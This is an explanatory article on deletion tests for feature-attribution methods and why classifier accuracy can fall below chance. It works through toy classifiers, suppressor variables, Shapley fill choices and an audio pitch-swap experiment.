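# Below-chance accuracy after removing the inputs an explanation ranks highest

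## Deletion tests and what accuracy below chance means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a network labelled a particular photograph "sheep". Attribution methods address this question one input at a time by giving each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a moment of sound) a score for its importance to the model's output. For images, the scores form a heatmap. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

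A person looking at a photograph can't settle such disagreements, because they don't know which pixels the network used. Researchers therefore use a deletion test. They remove the features that the explanation ranks highest, run the classifier again and measure how much its accuracy drops. If the explanation's scores are right, accuracy should drop quickly.

When a deletion test removes the inputs an explanation ranks highest, the model's accuracy sometimes falls below chance, the rate expected from blind guessing. Loss of information alone cannot cause this, because a model with no information left can only guess, which would put its accuracy at chance. Something else must contribute. The deletion or the explanation may be faulty, or the result may even be a sign that the explanation was correct.

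### The test step by step

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out the procedure for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They take an image and a heatmap for the class the network predicts, divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and rank the squares by heatmap score. They overwrite the top square with random colours and record the network's score for that class, then repeat this down the ranking, leaving the earlier squares overwritten. The list of overwritten squares is the mask, and whatever replaces the original pixels is the fill value. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, which is 15.7% of the image. They used 5,040 images from each of three collections, and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness of the fill.

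Samek and colleagues call this order "most relevant first". Write f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) for the class score after k deletions. They average the drop f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) over all steps k from 0 to the last and over all images, and a larger average drop means a better heatmap. Deleting any part of an image tends to lower the score, so they judge each heatmap by how far its average drop exceeds that of a random ordering of the squares. Heatmaps built from derivatives did worse than random order on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, and they attribute this to the photographs lying outside the classifier's training data.

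The opposite order, "least relevant first", starts from the bottom of the ranking. The class score should hold steady for a long time and collapse only near the end, when the important squares are removed. Samek and colleagues measure the area between the two curves and treat a larger area as better. That area also depends on the fill value. They say a good fill destroys the local information "without introducing spurious structure", and they tried four fills (two kinds of random colour, an average colour, and blur) that gave visibly different curves for the same heatmaps.

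In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) turned the idea into the deletion metric. Their algorithm sets pixels to zero in batches, most important first, until every pixel is zero. After each batch, it records the probability that the network gives to the class it predicted for the intact image. These probabilities are plotted against the fraction of pixels removed. A sharp early drop, and so a small area under the curve, indicates a good explanation. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their own heatmaps scored 0.108 with a standard network, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a rival method.

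They chose zeros over blur because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings, whereas the aim of deletion, they write, is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But fooling a classifier is different from depriving it of information, and the metric rewards both.

To tell whether a model does worse than guessing, one has to measure its accuracy, which probability curves do not show directly. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the test called "remove-and-classify", in which one deletes features in order of score, measures accuracy at each step, and prefers the method with the steepest drop. It treats a small drop as evidence that the top-ranked features were not the most important. *TimeREISE* (2022) likewise computes its deletion scores for time series from classification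 accuracy. If a paper reports only the area under the accuracy curve, however, readers cannot tell whether accuracy fell below the guessing rate and then recovered. Partly for this reason, published work seldom states a below-chance figure outright, and readers have to look for one in the plots.

The documentation of Xplique, a software library from the research group DEEL, gives the usual expectation for how far accuracy should fall: with accurate explanations, the score "will quickly fall to the score of a random model". The same page warns against taking absolute values before ranking signed attributions, which are positive for features that favour the explained class and negative for features that count against it. Taking absolute values ranks strong evidence against the class alongside strong evidence for it, so the test deletes both together.

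### Why chance is not a floor

A random model's score is the score of any model whose answers are unrelated to the labels, which is a narrower condition than it sounds. A model can score lower than this, although chance is easily mistaken for the minimum.

Suppose there are K classes and the predictions are independent of the true labels. Then

P(correct) = Σₖ P(label = k) × P(prediction = k).

On a balanced test set with K classes, P(label = k) = 1/K for each k. If a model's predictions are independent of the labels, its accuracy is the sum over k of P(prediction = k) × 1/K, which equals 1/K because the prediction shares add up to 1. This is the chance level. It is the same whether the model guesses evenly, favours one class heavily, or gives the same answer every time, as some image classifiers nearly do when large parts of the picture are blank. Similarly, a model that returns the same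 class probabilities for every input gives the true class a probability of 1/K on average.

*AttributionLab* (2023) gives a very small example, with a training set of two images, one per class. Each image has one object in the centre and another at the edge. The trained network classifies both images correctly, and still does when given only the edge objects. Given only the central objects, it scores 50%. The paper concludes that the network had learned to use the edge objects and ignore the central ones. Removing the edge objects lowered accuracy to chance but not below it, as the identity requires for a network that cannot tell the two altered images apart.

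If independence between the altered inputs and the label forces accuracy to 1/K, then accuracy reliably below 1/K means that the altered inputs still depend on the label and that the model is using that dependence the wrong way round. With two classes, swapping the answers of a classifier that is right 38% of the time produces one that is right 62% of the time. With K classes, one can discard the model's answer and guess evenly among the rest. If the model's accuracy is a, this guess is right with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1), which exceeds 1/K exactly when a is below 1/K. The gain over chance can be tiny. For a model that is always wrong, the guess is right 11.1% of the time with ten classes, where chance is 10%, and about 0.1001% of the time with a thousand, where chance is 0.1%.

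When accuracy falls below chance, the remaining dependence between predictions and labels may come from the features that were kept or from the deletion itself, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Deletion can add label information because an attribution method ranks features for a particular class, so which positions are deleted can vary with the label. Training a new model on the altered inputs shows how much label information they contain, but not whether that information moves the original model toward or away from the correct label.

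Chance accuracy applies to the test set as a whole, so below-chance accuracy in a test of only some classes doesn't show that the model misread its inputs. For example, a two-class model that answers "cat" to everything scores 100% on the cats and 0% on the dogs.

### Separating the effect from bad luck

Calling accuracy "reliably" below chance requires a numerical threshold, because luck can push accuracy on a small two-class set as far below 50% as above it. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) demonstrated the upward case in *Exceeding chance level by chance*. Neuroscientists often classify brain signals from a few dozen trials and treat any accuracy above 50% as a finding. Combrisson and Jerbi ran standard classifiers on random noise and got accuracies of 70% and higher on small two-class sets.

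Their remedy works in both directions. If the model is guessing, the number of correct answers among n items follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1/K, and the chance of z or fewer correct is

P(X ≤ z) = Σᵢ₌₀ᶻ C(n, i) (1/K)ⁱ (1 − 1/K)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For two balanced classes and 100 items, 38 or fewer correct has a probability of about 0.01. This matches the threshold of 62% that Combrisson and Jerbi list for 100 items at the 0.01 level, because the two-class distribution is symmetric around one half. Their thresholds also show how much the sample size matters: the equivalent line below chance lies at 25% for 20 items and at 44.8% for 500.

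With more classes the symmetry goes, and so does the room underneath.

| Classes | Test items | Expected correct by chance | Correct answers at or below which luck is an unlikely cause | Probability by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 38 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 100 | 25 | 14 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 3 | 0.008 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | none (even zero is common) | 0.37 for zero |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 33 | 0.007 |

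The fourth row shows why below-chance accuracy is hard to detect on ImageNet. A model that guesses at random has a 37% probability (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of misclassifying all of 1,000 images. That probability falls below 1% only with at least 4,603 images, all misclassified. Even with the full validation set of 50,000 images, the experimenter has to distinguish an accuracy of 0.066% from 0.1%, a gap too small to see on an ordinary accuracy plot. The absence of below-chance reports from ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that the effect is absent there.

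The binomial formula assumes independent items, and ten versions of one photograph with different random fills are not independent. The formula also does not suit cross-validation, in which researchers train on part of a small data set, test on the remainder, and rotate until every item has been tested. *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)*, a paper on software for analysing brain scans, points out that accuracies obtained this way do not follow a binomial distribution and recommends permutation tests instead, with some caution about how to run them. If a deletion curve has twenty points, the lowest will look unusual more often than a single point fixed in advance. Dividing the significance threshold by twenty is a crude but safe correction.

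Base rates cause a subtler error. Many deletion tests keep only the items that the model classified correctly before any deletion, since only those answers can go from right to wrong. But this selection can unbalance the classes. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 items in class A and 60 of 100 in class B. The test set then has 150 items, of which 60% are A. If deletion makes the model answer B every time, its accuracy is 40%. Against a chance level of 50%, that looks significant (p ≈ 0.009), but the model is giving one fixed answer, not misreading the inputs. Given that it never answers A and always answers B, the correct chance level is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 40%, the same as its accuracy.

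Computing the sum with the actual shares of labels and predictions fixes this. A permutation test, which Combrisson and Jerbi also recommend, does so automatically. For a trained model, one records its predictions on the altered inputs, shuffles the true labels among the items many times, and computes the accuracy after each shuffle. Shuffling preserves both sets of shares but breaks any link between labels and predictions, so the shuffled accuracies show the range that chance can produce on that test set.

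### Three readings of the same number

If, after these checks, accuracy is still below the correct chance level by more than luck could explain, there are at least three possible reasons.

On the artefact reading, accuracy fell because the altered input misled the model. A photograph with black squares in it is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images the model was trained on. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) avoids measuring accuracy on blacked-out images because the model "may exhibit unreasonable behaviors" on them. Petsiuk and colleagues give an example from the reverse procedure, in which they add pixels to an empty canvas. If the visible region is oval, the classifier may report a balloon. Such false cues can explain below-chance accuracy only if they vary with the label, so that removing pixels from cat images, for example, tends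 to suggest a class other than "cat".

On the wrong-explanation reading, the scores are wrong, and the top-ranked features were not the evidence for the model's answer. Samek and colleagues describe one way this can happen. A derivative indicates which small changes would make an image more or less like a car to the network, but not which parts of the image support the answer "car". Overwriting the pixels with the largest derivatives may then push the model towards another class, even though the evidence for its first answer was elsewhere in the image.

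According to the opposing-evidence reading, the explanation was right. Inputs often contain evidence for several classes at once. When Samek and colleagues used a signed method to explain why an image of a handwritten 3 might be a 9, it marked the gap at the lower left as evidence for a 9 and the gap at the upper left, where a 9 would close its loop, as evidence against. If an explanation correctly identifies the features that favour the true class and the test deletes them, the remaining features may favour a different class. A model that processes those features just as it did before will then give the wrong answer.

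## Two classifiers small enough to check by hand

A below-chance result from a large neural network can have several explanations, because nobody can verify an explanation of such a network line by line. This section therefore uses two invented classifiers whose accuracy figures can all be calculated by hand. In one, the explanation is exact and the model does nothing unusual, yet accuracy falls to 38.5%. In the other, accuracy falls to zero after the test deletes an input that carries no information about the label.

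### Five votes

The label is +1 or −1, equally often. The input has five features, and each equals the label with probability 0.8, independently of the other four once the label is fixed. The classifier adds the five values and answers with the sign of the total, which is a majority vote. (If the total is zero, it tosses a coin.) It is right when at least three features match the label:

P(correct) = 10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942.

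No classifier can do better on these data. The total is a plain sum, so each feature's contribution is also unambiguous. A feature scores +1 if it votes for the predicted class and −1 if it votes against it.

Suppose the test now sets the four top-scored features to zero. A zero adds nothing to the total, so the one remaining vote determines the answer.

| Features matching the label | Probability | Answer before deletion | Remaining vote | Answer after deletion |
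|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3277 | right | with the majority | right |
| 4 | 0.4096 | right | against the majority | wrong |
| 3 | 0.2048 | right | against the majority | wrong |
| 2 | 0.0512 | wrong | against the majority | right |
| 1 | 0.0064 | wrong | against the majority | right |
| 0 | 0.0003 | wrong | with the majority | wrong |

The three rows that end in a right answer add up to an accuracy of 0.385. Zeroing four features at random instead leaves one vote that is right 80% of the time. Accuracy is lower with the signed ranking because it removes supporting votes first. If any vote goes against the majority, the remaining vote is one of those, and it is usually wrong because the majority is usually right.

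This is a pure case of the opposing-evidence reading. The altered inputs are technically out-of-distribution, since zeros never occur in the data, but a zero just adds no vote, and the model counts the other votes as before.

With zero to five features deleted, accuracy is 94.2%, 86.5%, 78.8%, 58.7%, 38.5% and 50%. It is below chance only after four deletions, and its exact value there depends on choices that papers often mention only in passing. If the test keeps only the inputs that the model classified correctly at the start, accuracy after four deletions is 0.3277/0.9421, or 34.8%. If the test instead ranks features for the true class rather than the predicted one, accuracy is 32.8%, because the answer is then correct only when all five features voted correctly.

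### An input that never varies

The second classifier has two features and computes

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(2x₂ − 1),

again answering with the sign. In the data x₁ is the label itself and x₂ is always 1, like a status flag that nobody ever switched off. On every real input f equals x₁, so accuracy is 100%. Set x₂ to zero and f becomes −x₁, which is wrong every time. Yet x₂ can't carry label information, because it has the same value in every input.

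Three common attribution methods all rank x₂ first:

- The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each feature. For x₁ it is 2x₂ − 1 = 1, and for x₂ it is 2x₁, which has size 2.
- Input times gradient multiplies each of those rates by the feature's value. Measured in favour of the predicted class, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 2.
- Shapley values average the change a feature makes to the output over every order in which the features could be added. Take zero as the value of a feature not yet added. Adding x₁ first moves the output from 0 to −x₁; adding it second moves the output from 0 to x₁. These cancel, so x₁ scores 0. Adding x₂ first changes nothing, and adding it second moves the output from −x₁ to x₁. The average is x₁, so x₂ scores 1 in favour of the predicted class and takes all the credit.

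The example is the case c = 2 of the family f = x₁ + c·x₁(x₂ − 1). Every member gives identical answers on the data, so no value of c fits the training data better than another. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output to (1 − c)x₁, which has the wrong sign exactly when c is greater than 1. Input times gradient gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1 and c, while their Shapley values are 1 − c/2 and c/2. Both methods therefore rank x₂ first exactly when c is greater than 1, and so in the same models that give the wrong sign when x₂ is deleted.

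*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a milder version of the same fault with a diagram of two clouds of points, one red and one blue, plotted on x and y axes. The data determine only part of the boundary between the classes. The rest runs through a region with no points, and its position there depends on accidents such as the network's random starting weights. Setting y to zero for every point moves both clouds into that empty region, where the red points land on the blue side of the boundary. Accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, and anyone using a deletion test would wrongly conclude that y was the key feature.

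Accuracy stops falling at chance because the classifier now calls everything blue. It would fall below chance only if some blue points were also classified as red. In the second classifier, every point in both classes moves to the wrong side. Qin and colleagues propose a remedy called DoRaR, which trains a second network to rebuild a natural-looking input from the features that were kept, then gives that input to the classifier. For the second classifier, this would mean putting the 1 back.

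### Controls on both classifiers

A researcher could not tell what caused the accuracies of 38.5% and 0% from the numbers alone, but could distinguish the two cases by changing the test one step at a time.

| Version of the test | Five votes | Constant input |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top-ranked features, fill with zero | 38.5% | 0% |
| Delete the same number at random | 80% | 25% |
| Use the mask computed for another input | 80% | 0% |
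| Rank by magnitude, break ties at random | 80% | 0% |
| Fill with draws from each feature's own distribution | 45.7% | 100% |
| Retrain a model on the altered inputs | 61.5% | 100% |

In the second classifier, even deleting an input at random lowers accuracy below chance. Half the time this removes x₁, which makes the output zero and the answer a coin toss, and half the time it removes x₂, which makes the answer wrong. Average accuracy is therefore 25%. When a random order also takes a model below chance, the ranking can't be the only cause.

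Borrowing another input's mask keeps the number of blanks and their usual positions but cuts the tie between the blanks and this input's values. For the five votes, the remaining vote is again an ordinary one, right 80% of the time. For the constant input nothing changes, because every input has the same mask. (With photographs, masks can differ in shape as well as position, which makes the swap harder to interpret.)

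Ranking by magnitude discards the signs. All five votes have magnitude 1, so they tie and the deletion is random. The recovery is this clean partly because the example is symmetric. In a model whose features have unequal weights, a magnitude ranking would mix strong votes for the class with strong votes against it. In the other classifier, the constant input has the larger score with or without signs, so accuracy stays at 0%.

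Changing the fill value has the opposite pattern. Each of the five features is +1 or −1 equally often, so drawing replacements from its own distribution adds four random votes to the one that remains. The total follows the remaining vote if at least two of the four random votes agree with it, which has probability 11/16. Accuracy is then

0.385 × 11/16 + 0.615 × 5/16 = 0.457.

The random votes weaken the effect but don't remove it. A study would need roughly 750 test items for an accuracy of 45.7% to count as below 50% at the 0.01 level, so a small study would probably miss it. For the constant input, the only value available to draw is 1, so both the input and the accuracy return to what they were.

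Drawing each feature separately works here only because x₂ is constant. Suppose the model were f = x₁(2x₂x₃ − 1), where x₂ and x₃ are copies of the same coin toss, +1 or −1. Zeroing x₂ still gives 0% accuracy. Drawing a new x₂ from its own distribution gives 50%, because x₂ then disagrees with x₃ half the time, which never happens in the data. Accuracy returns to 100% only if the draw takes x₃ into account. Sarpong and Commey recommend fills of this kind, which keep the altered input close to real data, but note that they require an extra model that also has to be validated.

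Retraining helps least in telling the two classifiers apart. A new model trained on the five-vote inputs after deletion learns to predict the opposite of the one remaining vote, which is right 61.5% of the time. A new model trained on the other classifier's inputs learns to copy x₁ and is always right. Reversing the original models' answers would give exactly the same accuracies, so the researcher learns nothing new from the above-chance scores. The 100% does show that deleting x₂ destroyed no label information. But the researcher might infer from the 61.5% that the original five-vote model had misread its inputs, when it counted the remaining vote correctly. The deletion rule reversed the relationship between that vote and the label.

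The 61.5% figure also depends on breaking ties at random. If the software deletes earlier features first among tied features, the fifth feature always remains after a unanimous vote. A retrained model can then reach 80% accuracy by predicting the remaining vote when it is in fifth position and the opposite otherwise. The original model ignores position, so its accuracy is 38.5% under either rule.

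### Two ways for an explanation to be wrong

Ranking x₂ first is correct as a description of the function, because the output is twice as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁, and changing x₂ from 1 to 0 reverses the answer. But the ranking is completely wrong about which feature carries information about the label, since x₁ carries all of it. An explanation can therefore have two separate faults: it can be wrong about the function the model computes, or wrong about which features carry information in the data. The explanation of the five-vote classifier has neither fault.

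Two of the three readings therefore hold at once for the constant input. The artefact reading holds because the altered input misled the model. The wrong-explanation reading holds, if "evidence" means information in the data, because the top-ranked feature was not evidence for the label. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* makes the general point that attribution methods describe mathematical properties of a function, and that calling those properties "importance" needs separate justification.

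*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the dispute its usual name. It compared two kinds of Shapley value that differ in how they fill in missing features. The interventional kind draws the missing features independently of the ones kept, so it can feed the model impossible combinations. The observational kind draws them from their distribution given the kept features, so it stays within the data but can credit a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the observational values still gave it credit because it correlates with the inputs.

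Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and give an example favoring each option. For a loan applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced as many as ten of them, in that order, with their averages, and measured how far the predicted odds of default fell. The odds fell much faster when features were replaced in the interventional order. This is a deletion test with the mean as fill value, and the result was almost guaranteed because the model was linear in the log odds. In a linear model, the interventional value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly how much the output falls when feature i is set to its mean.

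Their other case is about biology rather than any particular model. They simulated a drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes. Someone deciding which genes to test next would rather have the credit spread over a correlated group than placed on the one gene the model used.

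That division of labour seems right for linear models, but the second classifier reveals a difficulty. Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁. On the data, f and g always agree, so no test on real inputs could distinguish them. Yet with zero as the fill, Shapley values give all the credit to x₂ in f and to x₁ in g. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) showed how to build such pairs for almost any model. Inputs in real data usually obey constraints, here x₂ − 1 = 0. Adding a multiple of x₂ − 1 anywhere in the formula therefore leaves every output on the data unchanged, and f is built this way, as g plus 2x₁(x₂ − 1).

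Frye and colleagues also did this with a trained network. They took a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns over $50,000, and fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data, yet Shapley values computed with unrealistic fills dropped to zero for sex in the second version. Values computed with realistic fills stayed similar for both. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes a more extreme case from earlier work by Slack and colleagues. The models' predictions depended solely on sensitive features such as race, but after changes that affected the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, those features got no credit in the explanations.

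Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derived a limit on how far apart two such explanations can be. If two models agree on the data, their outputs never exceed B in size, and a share Q of the filled-in inputs falls within the data, then their outputs on partial inputs differ by at most 2B(1 − Q). f and g reach this limit. B is 1 for the feature range used here, Q is 0 when x₂ is set to zero, and the outputs −x₁ and x₁ differ by as much as 2. Lin and colleagues also distinguish weak implementation invariance, where models that agree on every conceivable input get equal attributions, from strong implementation invariance, where agreement on the data is enough. All removal-based methods have the weak kind, but of the fills they studied, only draws conditional on the kept features guarantee the strong kind.

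This can happen without an adversary. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to predict "dog" when many random pixels are black. An explanation of a dog photograph that replaces removed pixels with black would then partly reflect that tendency.

Realistic fills solve the problem for the constant input, because x₁ then gets all the credit under both f and g. Taufiq and colleagues object that the resulting attributions no longer show which of two correlated features a model depends on. They propose a compromise that sets features by intervention but ignores any resulting input outside the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) moves furthest from intervention. It estimates attributions from the data and the predictions alone, without running the model on new inputs, so it could never distinguish f from g.

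Realistic fills also do not make rankings unique. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two correlated features have equal effects, any model that ranks one above the other has an equally accurate counterpart with the ranking reversed, even when the fills are conditional. This does not contradict Frye and colleagues, because the two models have the same overall error but their outputs differ on some real inputs.

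### Suppressor variables

A constant input is an extreme case of a feature that affects the function's output but carries no information about the label. A more common case is a suppressor variable, which is statistically unrelated to the label but improves predictions by helping the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature that is related to it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women. If the disease is equally common in both, sex alone doesn't help predict it, but a model that subtracts the normal level for each sex diagnoses more accurately. A clinician who sees "sex" ranked as important may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

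Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, set out the simplest version. The label z is +1 or −1, and

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η,

where η is noise independent of z. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers z perfectly. Its weights are equal in size, so a gradient gives the suppressor as much importance as the informative feature. They worked through a dozen or so methods on a more general version with correlated Gaussian noise, and found that the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and both kinds of Shapley value discussed above all credit the suppressor. Methods based on how each feature varies with the model's output, taken one feature at a time, give it zero.

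Deletion tests do not detect the problem. If η follows a standard normal distribution, zeroing x₂ leaves z + η, whose sign is right 84.1% of the time. Accuracy has fallen from 100%, so an explanation that ranked x₂ highly scores well on the test. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, make this objection to deletion tests in general, including those that retrain. Retraining on x₁ alone also gives 84.1%, because the model needs x₂ to remove the noise. Removing the suppressor therefore lowers accuracy even after retraining, whereas removing the constant input did not.

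Always deleting the suppressor, x₂, can't take this model below chance. For any continuous distribution of η, accuracy with x₂ set to zero is ½ + ½P(−1 < η < 1), which is never less than one half. Always deleting x₁ leaves pure noise and exactly 50% accuracy. But a signed ranking made separately for each input can take accuracy below chance. Let u be z times η. The two features contribute 1 + u and −u towards the correct class, and the test deletes whichever is larger. The answer stays right only if the smaller contribution is also positive, which requires u to lie between −1 and 0 and has probability 34.1%. With masks taken from other inputs, accuracy is 60.5%. The mechanism is the same as in the five-vote classifier, but here one of the two "votes" carries no label information by itself.

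Haufe and colleagues want a feature to count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. By that rule, x₂ does not count as important in either the constant-input or the suppressor example. The rule works well for a doctor looking for risk factors. It fits less well with a deletion test, which measures what a given model does, because the suppressor model does depend on x₂. Martin and Haufe (2026) also acknowledge in *cc-Shapley* that the rule can't be applied safely by checking features one at a time. If the label is the product of two independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, neither toss alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it.

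In Martin and Haufe's own example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood sugar test. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise blood sugar, so for a given test result, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes. This inference is sound, but a reader might take it to mean that a big breakfast protects against the disease. Martin and Haufe's alternative sets the other features by intervention, using a causal diagram that someone must supply, and gives breakfast no importance.

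It is less clear how much suppressors matter in image networks. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats, with the same watermark on half of each, or with no watermark. The watermark should have stood out mainly in the first condition if attributions followed label information, and in the second as well if suppression were the main cause. Five attribution methods highlighted it in all three conditions. Its presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance given to that region, while its relationship to the class during training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network.

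These results are strong evidence against using such maps to find information about the label. They are weaker evidence that the maps misdescribe the function the network computes, because a network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one. The networks trained without watermarks scored slightly lower on a test set where half the images had them, at 0.87 against 0.90 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing.

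## Speech and brain-scan classifiers: two uses of the chance line

Networks that classify speech or brain scans are too large to check by hand, but two groups of researchers have drawn conclusions about them by comparing their accuracy with chance. One group changed its recordings in a way meant to push accuracy below chance, and took the fall as support for an explanation. The other group concluded that the model had no useful information left once its accuracy first reached chance.

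### Moving a voice into the other sex's range

Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, recorded 60 people saying each English digit from zero to nine 50 times. They called the 30,000 recordings AudioMNIST and trained networks to identify either the digit or the speaker's sex. For the second task, they kept the 12 women and 12 randomly chosen men, divided them into four groups of three women and three men, and used each group once as the test set. A network trained on spectrograms, which are images of how much sound energy lies at each frequency over time, identified the speaker's sex correctly 95.87% of the time.

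To explain its answers they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a signed attribution method that starts from the output score for a class and shares it out backwards, layer by layer. Suppose unit j has relevance Rⱼ, and unit i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ to its input. Unit i then receives

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ,

and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. If three inputs contribute 4, 3 and −1 to a unit with relevance 6, they receive 4, 3 and −1. The shares always add up to the amount the unit had, so the total stays the same down to the input.

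In the example spectrograms, most of the relevance lay at low frequencies. Becker and colleagues guessed that the network used the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, and its harmonics, which are whole multiples of it. To test this, they scaled the frequency axis of the men's spectrograms by 1.5 and the women's by 0.66, so that each voice's fundamental and harmonics roughly matched those of the other sex. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points across the four test groups. They called this "well-below chance" and noted that the network now classified speakers as the opposite sex about 80% of the time.

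The result is unlikely to be luck. The groups are balanced, so even a network that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Each speaker supplied 500 recordings, which rules out a binomial threshold for 12,000 independent items, but one can treat the four groups as the data points instead. Their mean is then about 4.7 standard errors below 50%, for a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.01. (This is approximate, because the four networks shared training speakers.)

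If a network relied on pitch alone, deleting the pitch information from every recording would leave it with nothing to use, and its accuracy would be 50%. The swap instead replaces that information with evidence for the other class. With a perfect swap, the same network's accuracy would be about 4%, its original error rate. The hypothesis therefore predicts below-chance accuracy, whereas a fall to 50% would have suggested that the network could not interpret the altered spectrograms.

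However, the alteration depends on the speaker's sex, and so does any side effect. Squeezing a woman's spectrogram leaves the top third empty. A network that happened to associate an empty strip with men would misclassify her for a reason unrelated to pitch. This can't explain the whole result, because stretching a man's spectrogram leaves no empty strip. With balanced groups, an overall accuracy of 20.3% means the network was still right on at most 40.6% of the men's recordings.

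The two sexes received different alterations, and that difference matters. In a later experiment on the same data, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, added noise only to the spoken zeros and trained a digit classifier on the altered data. The classifier then labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero", whatever the digit. Adding the noise to every recording in a balanced test set would therefore bring accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten digits. Accuracy would fall further only if the false cue varied with the label.

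The swap tests more than pitch, because rescaling the whole axis also moves the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that give a voice its timbre. According to *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, the average fundamental is about 120 Hz for men and 200 Hz for women, while *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices* puts the difference in formant spacing at only 15–20%. A factor of 1.5 moves a typical man's fundamental to 180 Hz, somewhat short of a typical woman's, but moves his formants well past hers. (The shortfall in pitch is larger with the female-to-male ratio of 1.81 given in *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*.) A network that used only formants could therefore have produced the same 20.3%. Formants can be enough for human listeners. The review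 *Voice gender diversity* reports that the second formant predicts perceived gender in whispered speech, which has no fundamental. Shifting the pitch while holding the formants in place would separate the two cues.

Vielhaben and colleagues provide some further support for pitch. They extended LRP from a waveform's samples to its frequencies and applied it to a network that classifies speakers' sex from waveforms. Relevance was highest at 99–156 Hz for men and 182–255 Hz for women, along with some harmonics. The first band nearly matches the range they give for men's fundamentals (85–155 Hz), and the second lies inside the range for women's (165–255 Hz). But this is a different network, and the evidence again comes from LRP. When they trained another network on the frequency amplitudes, its relevance scores correlated at only 0.43 with those of the waveform network, so findings about one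 network may not carry over to another.

Becker and colleagues took their results to confirm that the networks rely heavily on the features LRP marked. The swap supports a weaker claim, because it tests a hypothesis that people formed by looking at heatmaps when they already knew that pitch distinguishes men from women. Even if the heatmaps had been wrong, someone could have guessed pitch, made the same swap and got the same accuracy.

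### Loud samples as a control

For the waveform networks, Becker and colleagues ran an ordinary deletion test, which depends directly on the scores. They set samples of the signal to zero at random, by amplitude with the loudest first, or by LRP relevance. Zeroing 1% of the signal lowered digit accuracy from 92.53% to 92% in random order, 85% by amplitude and 77% by relevance.

The amplitude order is the more informative comparison. Under most LRP rules, as Vielhaben and colleagues note, a sample's relevance is its value multiplied by some coefficient, so loud samples tend to rank high whatever the network has learned. Zeroing a loud sample also distorts the waveform more than zeroing a quiet one. Accuracy fell by 15.5 points when samples were zeroed in relevance order and by 7.5 in amplitude order, so a rule that doesn't use the network produces about half the drop. The other 8 points are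 evidence for LRP, but the comparison is imperfect because the two orders may spread their zeros differently over time. A stricter control would zero a nearby sample of equal amplitude but low relevance in place of each top-ranked one.

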